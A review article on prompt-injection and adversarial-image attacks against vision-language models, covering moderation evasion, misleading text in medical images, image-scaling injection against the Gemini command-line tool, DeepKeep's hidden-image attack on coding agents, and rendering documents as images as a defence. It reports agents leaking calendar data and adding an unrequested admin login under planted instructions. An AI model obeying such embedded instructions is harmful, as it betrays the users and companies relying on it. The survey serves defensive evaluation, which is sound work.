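In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) came close to measuring moderation decisions on commercial models. They used attack techniques about ten years old against models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In one example, they asked a model whether an inappropriate picture was suitable to post on X, and it called the picture "perfectly good content". Across hundreds of attempts to get such pictures accepted or to make models misidentify people, success rates for six models ranged from 22% to 100%.

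A chatbot's opinion about a post is not the same as a moderation system's decision, and none of these researchers tested the system that Meta uses for posts and adverts. But the ETH Zurich study explains why a company cannot solve the problem by training its model to follow the rules more strictly. The model already follows the rules, but it misinterprets the picture it applies them to. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an attacker can test altered pictures on a private account before using one in public.

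Commercial moderation services make mistakes on altered pictures, although the clearest evidence comes from edits that anyone could notice. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, tested OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud's SafeSearch on 1,000 pornographic images. They counted an edit as successful when a service flagged the original but passed the edited version. Of the images each service had flagged, inverting the colours, as in a photographic negative, worked on 44% for Amazon, 8% for OpenAI and 6% for Google. Turning the images grey worked on 1% to 4%.

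A photo app can make these edits in seconds, so someone who wants to post a banned picture may have little reason to calculate an adversarial perturbation. Viewers will still recognise the content if its colours look odd. Imperceptible changes are more useful when the attack would fail if a person noticed them. Shi and colleagues' attack depends on people sharing the pictures, and a seller who alters a product photograph to influence a shopping assistant needs it to look unaltered if someone inspects it later.

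### What compression, resizing and blurring achieve

Compression, resizing and blurring change pixel values, so they might destroy a carefully calculated pattern. They also take little computation, and most services already compress or resize images for other reasons.

Compression did little to stop the attacks in these tests. When Shi and colleagues compressed their altered photographs as JPEG files, the success rate against Llama Guard fell from 78.4% to 71.2%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried three levels of JPEG compression on 50 pictures. Their attack worked 96% of the time on GPT-4o and 94% on GPT-5 without compression, and 90% to 96% of the time with it. With so few pictures, these differences could easily be chance. In tests by Ren and colleagues, compression lowered the success rate on one model from 52.5% to 49.7%, and reducing the number of colour levels had even less effect.

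Resizing was no more effective, and the attack still succeeded 90% to 96% of the time. But the test images were 224 pixels square and the new sizes were 512 and 768 pixels, so the researchers apparently enlarged them. Shrinking a large photograph discards much more information, which could weaken the attack further, although it also helps attacks like the one by Trail of Bits.

Smoothing, which blends each pixel with its neighbours, worked better. The most effective kind replaced each pixel with a local average, but more than half of the attempts still succeeded on each model. The success rate fell from 96% to 62% on GPT-4o, from 94% to 56% on GPT-5 and from 78.4% to 61.4% on Llama Guard.

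Smoothing also makes legitimate images harder to read. On an invoice, it could blur the small characters of a bank account number, which models already confuse. In moderation, blurring every upload could help prohibited images get through, because blur was one of the edits that Alecci and colleagues used to try to get pornographic images past the three commercial services. Adjustable edits like blur worked better the more they altered the image.

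Operators could limit this damage by running the model on both the original image and a smoothed copy, and having a person check the image if the answers differ. This roughly doubles the cost of processing. On GPT-5, smoothing stopped about 40% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, so the comparison might reveal only that share. It would also send some legitimate images to staff, because smoothing sometimes changes the answer for those too. The studies do not report how often this happens, so it is hard to tell whether the extra checks would be worth their cost.

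### Using several models

A service could run two guard models if a picture that fools one rarely fools the other. The low transfer rates in Shi and colleagues' study make this look promising, but the benefit depends on how the service combines the two models' answers.

Suppose each guard model misses 10% of harmful pictures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If the service blocks a picture when either model flags it, it misses 1% of harmful pictures and wrongly blocks about 2% of harmless ones. If it blocks a picture only when both models flag it, it wrongly blocks almost no harmless pictures but misses 19% of harmful ones.

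An attacker has to fool only one of the two models to get a harmless photograph rejected when one flag is enough to block it, or to get a banned picture accepted when blocking requires two flags. A service could avoid both problems by having a person review pictures on which the models disagree, but it would then have to pay for that person's time as well as for the second model.

The two models' errors are also unlikely to stay independent once attackers know which models the service uses, because attackers can build a picture to fool both, much as the transfer studies build pictures using several encoders. If both guard models share an encoder, the second would add little protection even against an attacker who knew about only one of them.

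Asking a single model several questions is cheaper and can reveal some altered pictures, but not all. Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, altered pictures so that a model refused or failed to answer some questions while answering others normally. They wanted to protect privacy, for example by blocking questions about a person's age but not about the buildings in the background. Their pictures blocked over 90% of the private questions and left more than 90% of the others unaffected. The experiments used an older open model, and the effect transferred poorly to some other models. Still, a company cannot assume a picture is unaltered because a model describes it correctly, and would need to ask the question its decision depends on.

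### Training models on altered pictures

In adversarial training, developers create altered pictures and teach the encoder to treat them like the originals, so that small changes move the embedding less. This addresses the weakness in the encoder itself and, unlike smoothing, does not blur the images that the service receives.

This defense requires developers to calculate new attacks throughout training, which takes a lot of computing power. The resulting encoder may also be less accurate on ordinary pictures, and Zini and colleagues cite earlier research that found such a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. For a company that reads millions of genuine invoices and few altered ones, even a small loss of accuracy could cost more than the prevented attacks would have.

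The protection may also be narrow. Ren and colleagues tested their attack on two models with encoders trained to resist altered pictures, TeCoA and FARE. In a test where the model had to find the right caption for a picture, the attack succeeded 64.6% of the time against TeCoA and 52.2% against FARE, compared with 52.5% against an ordinary model. The attack also changed a word in the caption, which training on altered pictures would not prepare a model for. The result therefore shows that an attacker can get around a stronger encoder by changing something besides the picture, but not that adversarial training fails against altered pixels alone.

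### When the attacker knows the defence

The tests of smoothing and compression probably overstate how well these defences work, because both Shi and colleagues and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy altered their pictures first and applied the defence afterwards. An attacker who knows that a service smooths its images could look for changes that survive smoothing, much as Shi and colleagues looked for changes that work with any request. Similarly, an attacker can calculate a new change for an adversarially trained encoder if its parameters are public.

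Keeping the details of a defence secret helps somewhat, because the attacker has to guess or experiment. A company can also train its own encoder or adapt a public one, which makes a direct white-box attack harder. But transfer attacks have worked against GPT-5, Gemini and Claude even though their parameters are secret. A defence that works only while it is secret should count for little in a decision to remove human review.

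Human review is most useful against false rejections, because a person can see at a glance that a photograph of a van does not show a violent crime. Quick appeals can therefore undo most of the harm from altered harmless pictures, if a person, not the same guard model, handles them. Appeals do not help when the model accepts a banned picture, because the person who posted it will not appeal. Staff will find that picture only if another user reports it or the company regularly checks a sample of the images its model has passed.

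## Written instructions inside images

Vision-language models can read text in images, and many of their tasks depend on it, such as finding the total on a receipt. A person who controls an image can therefore influence the model's answer by typing instructions onto the picture. This is easier than using an adversarial perturbation, which the attacker has to calculate.

### Text in medical images

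Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested such attacks on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included liver scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and stained tissue. They asked four models to describe each image, and added an instruction to name the organ but say it looked healthy. They put this instruction in the user's message, in the image itself, or in another image sent just before it.

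The models missed many tumours even without the instruction. Adding it raised the miss rate, across all versions of the attack, from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. Faint text, which a busy doctor might overlook, worked about as well as clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models.

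These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the tests took place in mid-2024 and newer models have replaced all four. Every image showed a cancer, so the study could not test whether text can make a model report a tumour that isn't there. The researchers counted an answer as harmless if it included a statement that the model had left out the tumour as instructed. A doctor would notice that statement, but software that extracts only the diagnosis might miss it.

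Text can mislead a model even when nobody intends it to. Pathologists often write on glass slides, for example to note how many lymph nodes contain cancer. *A pen mark is all you need* (Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, first posted in December 2024) reports a survey of five German institutions that found pen marks on 18.1% of slides. The researchers gave Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o slides with correct labels, false labels or no labels. All three models were between 84% and 100% accurate with correct labels, but their accuracy fell to 0% with false ones.

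When the researchers put the logo of an invented prostate cancer centre on slides of ovarian cancer, and the reverse, the models identified the cancer correctly at most 9% of the time, compared with 18% to 43% without a logo. The logos had this effect even though a logo is much weaker evidence of a diagnosis than a pathologist's note, which is usually right.

### Later tests on newer models

Newer models have the same weakness. In *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on close-up images of 26 melanomas and 26 harmless moles. They added one small word in a corner of each image, "benign" on the melanomas and "malign" on the moles. Accuracy fell from about 60% to less than 2% for every model.

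The researchers present this as an upper limit, because the word was always wrong and a real attacker may not know the diagnosis. The models were also hardly better at telling melanomas from moles than guessing, which would have been right half the time, so they had little visual evidence to outweigh a written label.

The attack would have been hard to detect from the answers. The models' stated confidence did not fall overall, and repeated queries produced the same wrong answer at least 98% of the time. The word worked just as well in the file's metadata, which is information about the image that is stored in the file but not normally displayed. Güler and colleagues used the ordinary web versions of the models and did not establish how the metadata reached the models.

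False text in an image may mislead a model less often when the picture itself is clear. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, added false status messages, such as one stating that the system had detected no polyp, to 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies. When the message stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 74% to 22% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 80% to 50% for the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. On ten clips with visible bleeding, a false message lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%.

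The contrast with the skin images suggests that text influences models most when the image is ambiguous, although the two studies used different models and messages. If so, decisions about faded receipts and borderline posts would be especially easy to manipulate.

Zhang and colleagues also tried messages disguised as routine readouts from surgical equipment, which usually did less harm than the obvious message. They concluded that a surgical team watching the screen would not be a sufficient safeguard. That may be true, but they did not test whether surgeons noticed the messages.

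### When a model can read the words

Text in an image affects a model only if the model can read it. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Cisco researchers Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) measured how much legibility matters. They gave four models 1,000 prompts asking for harmful content, such as abusive text or help with a crime, each as plain text and as black type on a white image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They varied the type size from 6 to 28 pixels, then rotated, blurred or otherwise degraded the images with 20-pixel type.

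The table shows the percentage of prompts each model complied with. The last four rows come from a separate run, so the result for unaltered 20-pixel type appears twice.

| Form of the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |
| Image, 20-pixel type | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| Image, 6-pixel type | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
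| Second run, 20-pixel type | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| Rotated by 30 degrees | 6.1 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| Moderate blur | 5.5 | 14.9 | 73.5 | 38.3 |
| Heavy blur | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |

Qwen's result for the same images changed by almost five points between the runs, so small differences in the table mean little. But tiny type and heavy blur have large effects on every model. In a blog post about the study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues write that models begin to read reliably when type is about 8 to 10 pixels. Increasing the size further made little difference.

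Ordinary print is well above this threshold. When a service reduces an A4 page to 1,307 pixels in height, as in Anthropic's example, 11-point type is about 17 pixels. A company therefore cannot blur an instruction in normal type enough to hide it without making the rest of the invoice unreadable too.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also compared the embedding of each image with the embedding of the same words as text. The closer the two were, the more often the prompt succeeded. Across the type sizes, the correlation between distance and success was between -0.71 and -0.93, where -1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They suggest that companies could use this distance to flag risky images with little computation.

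The evidence for that use is weak. The correlation is based on averages for twelve type sizes, and it probably arises largely because models could not read the smallest type. A company also does not know the attacker's words in advance, so it could only compare an image with known attacks. An attacker may be able to shorten the distance, too. The second part of Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels* series describes small changes to degraded images that bring a model's interpretation of them closer to the original text.

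GPT-4o and Claude complied far less often when the prompt was an image, but images are still a risk for both. More than half of GPT-4o's drop comes from prompts that include computed strings of characters, which worked 76.4% of the time as text and 4.9% as images. Another group, written in ordinary language, still worked 38.4% of the time as images. The researchers turned off the safety filters around the three commercial models, so a company that keeps them on might see lower rates.

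A more basic limitation is that the experiment measured compliance with harmful requests, not diversion from a business task. The researchers told each model to follow the instructions in the image, so the only reason to refuse was that the content was harmful. Approving an invoice, by contrast, is a normal task, and a model should refuse a planted instruction to approve one only because the instruction came from the supplier. A low compliance rate in Cisco's test is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist such an instruction.

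### Images that change when a service shrinks them

Instructions planted in an image can do more damage when the model is an "agent", meaning it can open files, send messages or change code on a user's behalf. In August 2025, Trail of Bits attacked one such agent, the Gemini command-line tool, with instructions that became legible only after the image was shrunk.

Software shrinks an image by calculating each new pixel from a group of old ones, giving some more weight than others. An attacker who knows the exact method can arrange the old pixels so that the small version shows something different. Trail of Bits worked out which method each product used and then got the attack to work on Gemini's web version and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI service.

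The Gemini tool sent out calendar data without user confirmation because the connector linking it to other services approved every action by default. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, and its post includes no response from Google.

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a less targeted version of this attack works. The researchers generated 300 images of 512 by 512 pixels and counted a success when a model found the hidden text in a smaller copy but not in the original. At 64 by 64 pixels, about the size of an icon, the attack succeeded 58.75% of the time on average across four commercial models. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels and 5.60% at 336. Unlike Trail of Bits, Zhao and colleagues did not tailor their images to a particular product's resizing method, so a targeted attack might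 still work at the larger sizes.

The models read hidden instructions far more often than they acted on them. When Zhao and colleagues put the images on test web pages, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 67.67% of cases but took a related action in only 4%. With images from a simpler method, it took a related action in 2.33% of cases, a difference of five cases in 300 that could easily be chance. GPT-4o's results were similar, with related actions in 3.67% of cases.

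Trail of Bits recommends showing users the image that the model receives. This would help someone who uploads a single picture to a chatbot and looks at the preview. It would do little for a company that processes thousands of invoices a day, because nobody watches each upload, and it would not help when an agent fetches an image by itself. In both cases, the system could still reject oversized images, because that does not require anyone to look at them.

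### DeepKeep's claim about coding agents

In July, the security company DeepKeep (2026) announced an attack on coding agents that it calls InkJect. The attacker puts an image with hidden instructions in a public code repository. A developer then asks an agent to build something using that repository, and the agent reads the image as it works. In DeepKeep's one detailed example, the developer asked for a basic information page on a website. The agent also added a login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access to the site.

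DeepKeep names GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as vulnerable. The company says in its press release that success rates varied between models, but it does not give the rates or the number of attempts it made. DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in making them look serious.

DeepKeep says it informed OpenAI and Anthropic, but the release includes no reply from either and no independent test. IT-Online's news coverage repeated DeepKeep's account. *CodeIPI*, a public benchmark for coding agents, puts its instructions in issue descriptions, code comments and README files, so good results on it would not show that an agent can resist instructions in images.

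Some of DeepKeep's claims are exaggerated. It says that little more than a single academic paper has covered the attack, although Clusmann and colleagues had published their cancer study more than a year earlier and several other groups have worked on similar attacks. It also argues that images get past protections that stop the same attack in text. That may be true of filters that check only text, but in the experiments by Cisco and by Liu and colleagues, models usually followed instructions in images less often than instructions in text.

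The attack is plausible because there is good evidence that text in images can influence current models. How often it would work on a developer's real project is unknown.

### Scanning images for text

A company can scan images for text before its model receives them. This works best where the images should not contain any text. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, wrote false diagnoses on photographs of skin lesions and ran a text detector over them. The detector caught 83% of the altered photographs, at a setting that wrongly flagged about 5% of unaltered ones.

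A detector that flags any image containing text would be useless on receipts and invoices, because nearly all of them contain text. A company processing these documents would have to extract the words with OCR and have a guard model judge whether they were suspicious. DeepKeep reports that OCR-based scanners missed some text that vision-language models could read.

Zhao and colleagues developed a check for text that appears only when an image is shrunk. It compares what a model reads in the original with what it reads in nine smaller versions. The check cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the researchers adapted the attack to the check, the success rate was 15.0% with the check and 42.5% without it. Blurring, compression and other general filters had almost no effect.

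The check did not wrongly reject any of 70 ordinary images, but with so few images the true rate could be around 4%. It requires reading every image ten times and does not protect against instructions that are legible at full size.

Having a second component examine the same image offers limited protection, because the same false text can affect both components. Paul and colleagues tested a system in which one component searched a reference collection for similar lesions, while a small vision-language model made the diagnosis. When the system cropped the photograph to the lesion before searching, the false text was large enough for both components to read, and both gave the same wrong answer in 55% of cases. When the search used a shrunken version of the whole photograph, the text was often too small to affect the search, and the figure fell to 35%. Cropping made almost no difference to accuracy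 on unaltered photographs, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

### Training models to ignore instructions

Developers can train models to treat text in an image as material to process, not as instructions to follow. Gemini 2.5 Pro had better results than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which suggests that models can improve, but Zhang and colleagues did not establish whether such training was the reason.

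Companies that use a commercial model usually cannot train it in this way, but they can add a warning to their own instructions, with mixed results. Clusmann and colleagues added a reminder to follow the highest ethical standards, which reduced the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not help the other three models. In their study of pen marks, they told models to look only at the tissue and disregard labels and watermarks, but this made no significant difference when the labels were false.

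Asking models to reason step by step does not reliably help either. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ten bleeding clips, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% for Qwen but lowered it from 50% to 37% for OpenAI's o4-mini.

A model that never obeyed instructions in images could still be misled by content that isn't an instruction, such as the word "benign" or the logo of a cancer centre. A model that reads invoices has to rely on what the page states, including the total and the account number, so its developer cannot simply train it to ignore the text. The model would need to learn which statements to doubt, which is much harder.

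### Limiting what an agent may do

Limits on permissions work even when nobody detects the attack. Hidden instructions could make the Gemini tool leak the calendar only because it had permission both to read the calendar and to send email.

A company can limit the harm from instructions planted in an image by separating the model that reads the image from the software that acts on the result. For an invoice, the model might only fill in a form, and ordinary software would check the account number against the supplier's record. A planted sentence could still make the model fill in a field incorrectly, but it could not make the system email a file or add a new supplier.

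These limits make agents less useful, since agents are valued largely for handling tasks that nobody planned for in detail. They also do not protect the model's answer. A moderation model that can only label posts "safe" or "unsafe" can still choose the wrong label. The unwanted login system in DeepKeep's example required only permission to write code, which a coding agent needs anyway.

### Asking a person to approve actions

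Trail of Bits considers limits on an agent's actions the strongest defence, and recommends that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. The request for confirmation has to show what the agent will do. With only a general request to continue, a user would not know to stop an agent that is about to email calendar entries to a stranger. People who have to approve dozens of routine actions a day will probably stop reading the requests.

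Attackers can also target the approval step. In separate work, Trail of Bits bypassed human approval on three agent platforms and ran commands. The software should therefore enforce approval in a way that the model cannot change or avoid.

People have limited attention, so it makes sense to require their approval only for actions that could do serious harm and are hard to reverse, such as a payment to a new account, and to block actions the task does not need. With coding agents, it is natural to ask for approval before the code goes live. A developer who asked for an information page could then notice a new login system among the changes, but only if they read the code and not just the agent's description of it.

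## Instructions in document pages

An invoice or a CV consists mostly of text, so a planted instruction can sit among hundreds of legitimate words. A company that receives such documents as text can render them as page images before its model reads them. GPT-4o and Claude complied with Cisco's harmful prompts far less often when the prompts were images, so rendering might also protect a model from planted instructions.

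*Render Before Reading* proposed this defence in September 2026, based partly on an experiment. The researchers gave six models two contradictory instructions, such as to answer in French and to answer in German, one as text and the other as an image. When the models received only one instruction, they nearly always followed it, whether it was text or an image. When they received both, they followed the text at least twice as often as the image, and Kimi-K2.6 followed it about 300 times as often.

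Two months later, Liu and colleagues examined which planted instructions still work after rendering and how much accuracy a company loses by using it.

### The same document in two forms

Liu and colleagues used 191 English sources, each with a question and reference answers. Of these, 80 were research papers, 69 came from various other fields, and 42 were sets of passages that the model had to combine. The researchers added an instruction to each source without changing its facts. Six models each answered the question twice, once from the text and once from page images. The question, the facts and the wording of the instruction stayed the same, so a difference in how often a model followed the instruction should come from the form of the document.

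The planted instructions had three aims:

- **Adding a line:** the model should answer the question, then put a marker on a new line. The marker was a string that appeared nowhere in the original document or question.
- **Changing the format:** the model should put the marker and the answer on one line, separated by a vertical bar.
- **Replacing the answer:** the model should reply only "You are attacked!"

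An attack can succeed even when the model answers the question correctly. In one example, Qwen correctly gave 1961 as the birth year of the author of *Cock and Bull* from both forms of the document, but when it worked from the text, it also added the attacker's marker.

Every model also received a warning that the document was untrusted and that instructions in it had no authority.

### Results for six models

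The table shows how often, in per cent, each model did what the planted instruction asked.

| Model | Add a line: text | Add a line: image | Change format: text | Change format: image | Replace answer: text | Replace answer: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78 | 5.01 | 71.72 | 11.35 | 98.73 | 77.96 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95 | 0.00 | 72.12 | 0.00 | 29.53 | 1.12 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.46 | 0.00 | 5.11 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
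| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97 | 47.27 | 97.85 | 59.79 | 30.57 | 0.24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10 | 4.48 | 61.63 | 1.92 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87 | 0.61 | 89.26 | 6.69 | 3.60 | 0.00 |

The warning had little effect on most models when the document was text. Five of the six still added the line more than 60% of the time.

Rendering reduced every rate in the table, but by very different amounts. GPT-5-nano and Haiku 5.5 stopped adding the line altogether, although Haiku had rarely added it from text. Gemini still added it in almost half of cases. Qwen's results depended heavily on the attacker's aim. It added the line 5% of the time but replaced its whole answer 78% of the time, so a company that tested it only with added lines might think it safe.

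None of the three aims quite matches what a fraudster would want, such as changing one account number to another. An extra line is harmless, so a model has little reason to refuse to add it, while "You are attacked!" is so conspicuous that a model might well recognise it as an attack. A request to change an account number falls between the two, and the experiment does not show how often it would work.

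Most of the models were also small or inexpensive. Qwen3-VL-8B is small enough for the researchers to run themselves, and Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* describes Haiku 5.5 as the cheapest and fastest small model the company has released. A company that reads millions of pages may well choose such a model, so the results are relevant to document processing, but they are weaker evidence about the most capable models.

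*Render Before Reading* covers some larger models. In one test, researchers planted instructions in articles, emails, CVs and code to make a model take an unrelated action, such as transferring money. Seven fixed attacks almost never worked on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, even as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also large, but at least one attack worked in 98.2% of cases as text and 55.4% as images, so size alone does not guarantee resistance.

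### How the page looks and what the instruction says

Legibility affects instructions in documents much as it affects those in single images. Liu and colleagues varied the width of the page images given to Qwen and the size of the type. Increasing either one from its smallest to its largest setting raised the success rate for replacing the answer by more than 25 percentage points.

A company could make its pages deliberately coarse, but this would also make its model less accurate. Qwen scored 42.21 out of 100 on ordinary questions at the coarsest setting, compared with 48.72 at the default. Accuracy might fall more on invoices than on ordinary prose because invoices consist largely of tables. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested 18 models and systems on images with five kinds of distortion, including blur. Under the worst distortion, the systems kept on average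 about 83% of their accuracy on a group of images that included documents, receipts and handwriting, but only about 68% on charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

The wording and position of an instruction also affect whether a model follows it. In the main test, Qwen added the line for 5% of page images. When the instruction had a page to itself and referred to the user's question, Qwen added exactly the requested text 51% to 59% of the time. With the same arrangement on images, GPT-5-nano added the text in about 1% of cases.

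A separate test on Qwen suggests that the reference to the question was part of the reason. Instructions that included it succeeded in replacing the answer 18 to 30 percentage points more often than a generic instruction. To use this method, an attacker needs to know or guess the question. This is easy with invoices because the customer's software requests the same few fields every time.

An instruction that works well as text may be a poor choice for images. When the researchers added quotes from the document to the instruction, it worked about as well as the generic version in text but worse in images. A company that tests rendering only with attacks developed for text could therefore overestimate its protection.

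### Several attempts

Liu and colleagues tested repeated attempts, in which the attacker needed only one success per document. They wrote 16 versions of the instruction for each aim, ranked them by how well they worked on 30 documents, and then tried them in that order on 60 others.

When researchers tried one version of the attack, Qwen added the line 37 percentage points less often if the instruction was in an image rather than in text. The gap fell to 3 points when they tried eight versions. Gemini's gap also mostly closed for instructions to add a line or change the format, but not for instructions to replace the answer. GPT-5-nano remained harder to attack through images than through text, however many versions they tried.

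This attacker had the advantage of practising on the same model beforehand. A dishonest supplier can't normally see how a customer's system interprets an invoice, but can often buy access to the same commercial model and practise on it.

Published attack success rates are a poor guide to which model is safer when they are based on different numbers of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark of planted instructions. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with up to 15. With up to 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, recommends reporting both single-attempt and multiple-attempt rates.

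A company also can't reliably calculate the success rate for repeated attempts from the rate for a single attempt, or the reverse. If every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance, 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, not 2%. The difference is much larger for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on it through a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would succeed about 98% of the time, but the actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The actual rate is probably lower because nearly every version of an attack fails in some cases, while in others one succeeds quickly.

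Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than those who repeat similar attempts. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and building on the most promising versions. Each attack was text in the results a model received from other software, meant to make the model take an unrelated action.

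Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in that test, withstood the attack in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% after 320. When weaker models carried out the attack, it withstood 150 attempts in at least 96% of scenarios. After 320 attempts, the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood the attack in only 10% of scenarios, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 1%. Google DeepMind, where the researchers work, had turned off the separate defences that normally protect the Gemini models.

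Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which added a line in response to fewer than 1% of page images. Kurakin and colleagues did not attack the model through images, so the two results do not conflict. But Liu and colleagues used fixed instructions, and a persistent attacker might raise the rate considerably.

*Render Before Reading* offers the best evidence on how well rendering resists such attackers. Its researchers used two automated methods that improved their attacks through trial and error, and paid seven experts about $20,000 for 144 hours of work. They tried all the resulting attacks on an AI assistant doing banking tasks. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one attack worked.

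| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |

Rendering text as images made a very large difference for Haiku 4.5. The researchers told this model to act without asking for clarification because it otherwise often put off unclear payments, so attacks delivered as text may have succeeded more often than they would in normal use. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, rendering gave almost no protection against this collection of attacks. In a broader set of tasks, seven fixed attacks had succeeded against the same model in 49.2% of cases with images. A company that tested only with the fixed attacks would have thought that rendering protected the model about half the time.

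GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gained little from rendering because they already resisted most attacks in text. If a company can afford it, switching from a cheap model to one of these could reduce the risk more than rendering would.

### Errors and extra cost

Rendering the text as page images lowered accuracy on the original questions only slightly, if at all. Liu and colleagues scored each answer by how closely its words matched the reference answers. The six models' scores with page images were between 93% and 102% of their scores with text.

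A follow-up test used 191 new questions that each required two pieces of evidence from the document. Qwen's score fell from 59.22 with text to 36.71 with images, which is 61.99% of its text score. GPT-5-nano kept 89% and DeepSeek 97%, while Haiku, Gemini and GLM lost nothing. A company that tested Qwen only on simple questions would miss this weakness, which could matter for an invoice where the amount due depends on a discount stated on another page.

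Poor reading does not fully explain Qwen's resistance to attacks in images, however. On 46 sources where its answers fully matched the reference from both text and images, Qwen added the attacker's line 72% of the time from text but only 3% from images.

Long numbers are a more serious problem for payments. *Render Before Reading* asked models to copy pages exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 99.4% of all words correctly from images, but only 92.7% of items such as amounts, account numbers and email addresses. GPT-5.4 nano got 92.5% of these items right, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right. Many errors involved long runs of digits, where models dropped a zero or repeated part of the sequence. The account numbers in the test were unusually repetitive, so models might do better on real ones.

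A customer that renders every invoice to guard against planted instructions may send some honest suppliers' payments to the wrong account. Checking the account number against the supplier's record would catch these mistakes and many attacks.

Rendering also raised the cost of each task by 26% to 55% on two benchmarks of longer tasks, one in customer service and one in programming. Success rates fell by at most about two percentage points in customer service, but two of three models lost 9 or 10 points in programming, where a single wrong character can make an edit fail.

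When the researchers put each long text into a single tall image, Haiku 4.5's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 90% to 14%, largely because Anthropic's service rejected many of the images. Splitting the text into pages raised the rate to 99%.

### Reading an instruction without following it

An attack through an image might fail because the model cannot read the instruction, or because it reads the instruction and does not follow it. A company needs to know which, because an attack that failed only because the model couldn't read it could work on the next model if that model reads text in images more accurately.

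Liu and colleagues tested three models on 90 of their sources, checking separately whether each model could copy the planted passage word for word and whether it obeyed the passage when given the original question. From page images, Gemini copied the instruction to add a line 91% of the time but carried it out only 38% of the time. It copied the instruction to replace its answer 96% of the time but never obeyed it. GPT-5-nano copied just over half of the instructions to add a line or change the format but obeyed none of them.

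A model that fails to copy a passage may still have read it. When the instruction to replace its answer came as text, Qwen obeyed it in 89 of 90 cases and so copied the passage only 1% of the time.

One objection is that a request to copy a passage may make a model read it more closely than it would while answering a question. Another test partly addresses this by keeping the page images the same and changing the user's message to either allow or forbid following the document's instruction. The message did not repeat the instruction, so a model could follow it only by reading it from the page. With permission, Gemini added the line or changed the format every time, and Qwen did so much more often than without permission. GPT-5-nano still followed the instruction far less often from images than from text, so poor reading may account for more of its resistance.

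This result suggests a risk for companies that write their own instructions for a model. An accounts department might tell its model to follow the payment instructions on each invoice, meaning only the due date and bank details. The model could apply that to a planted instruction as well.

Qwen followed the planted instruction more often in OCR transcripts than in page images, even though the transcripts contained recognition errors. This also suggests that legibility is only part of the explanation. Correcting the errors in the planted instruction raised the rate by only about three percentage points, which could be chance.

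### What happens inside Qwen

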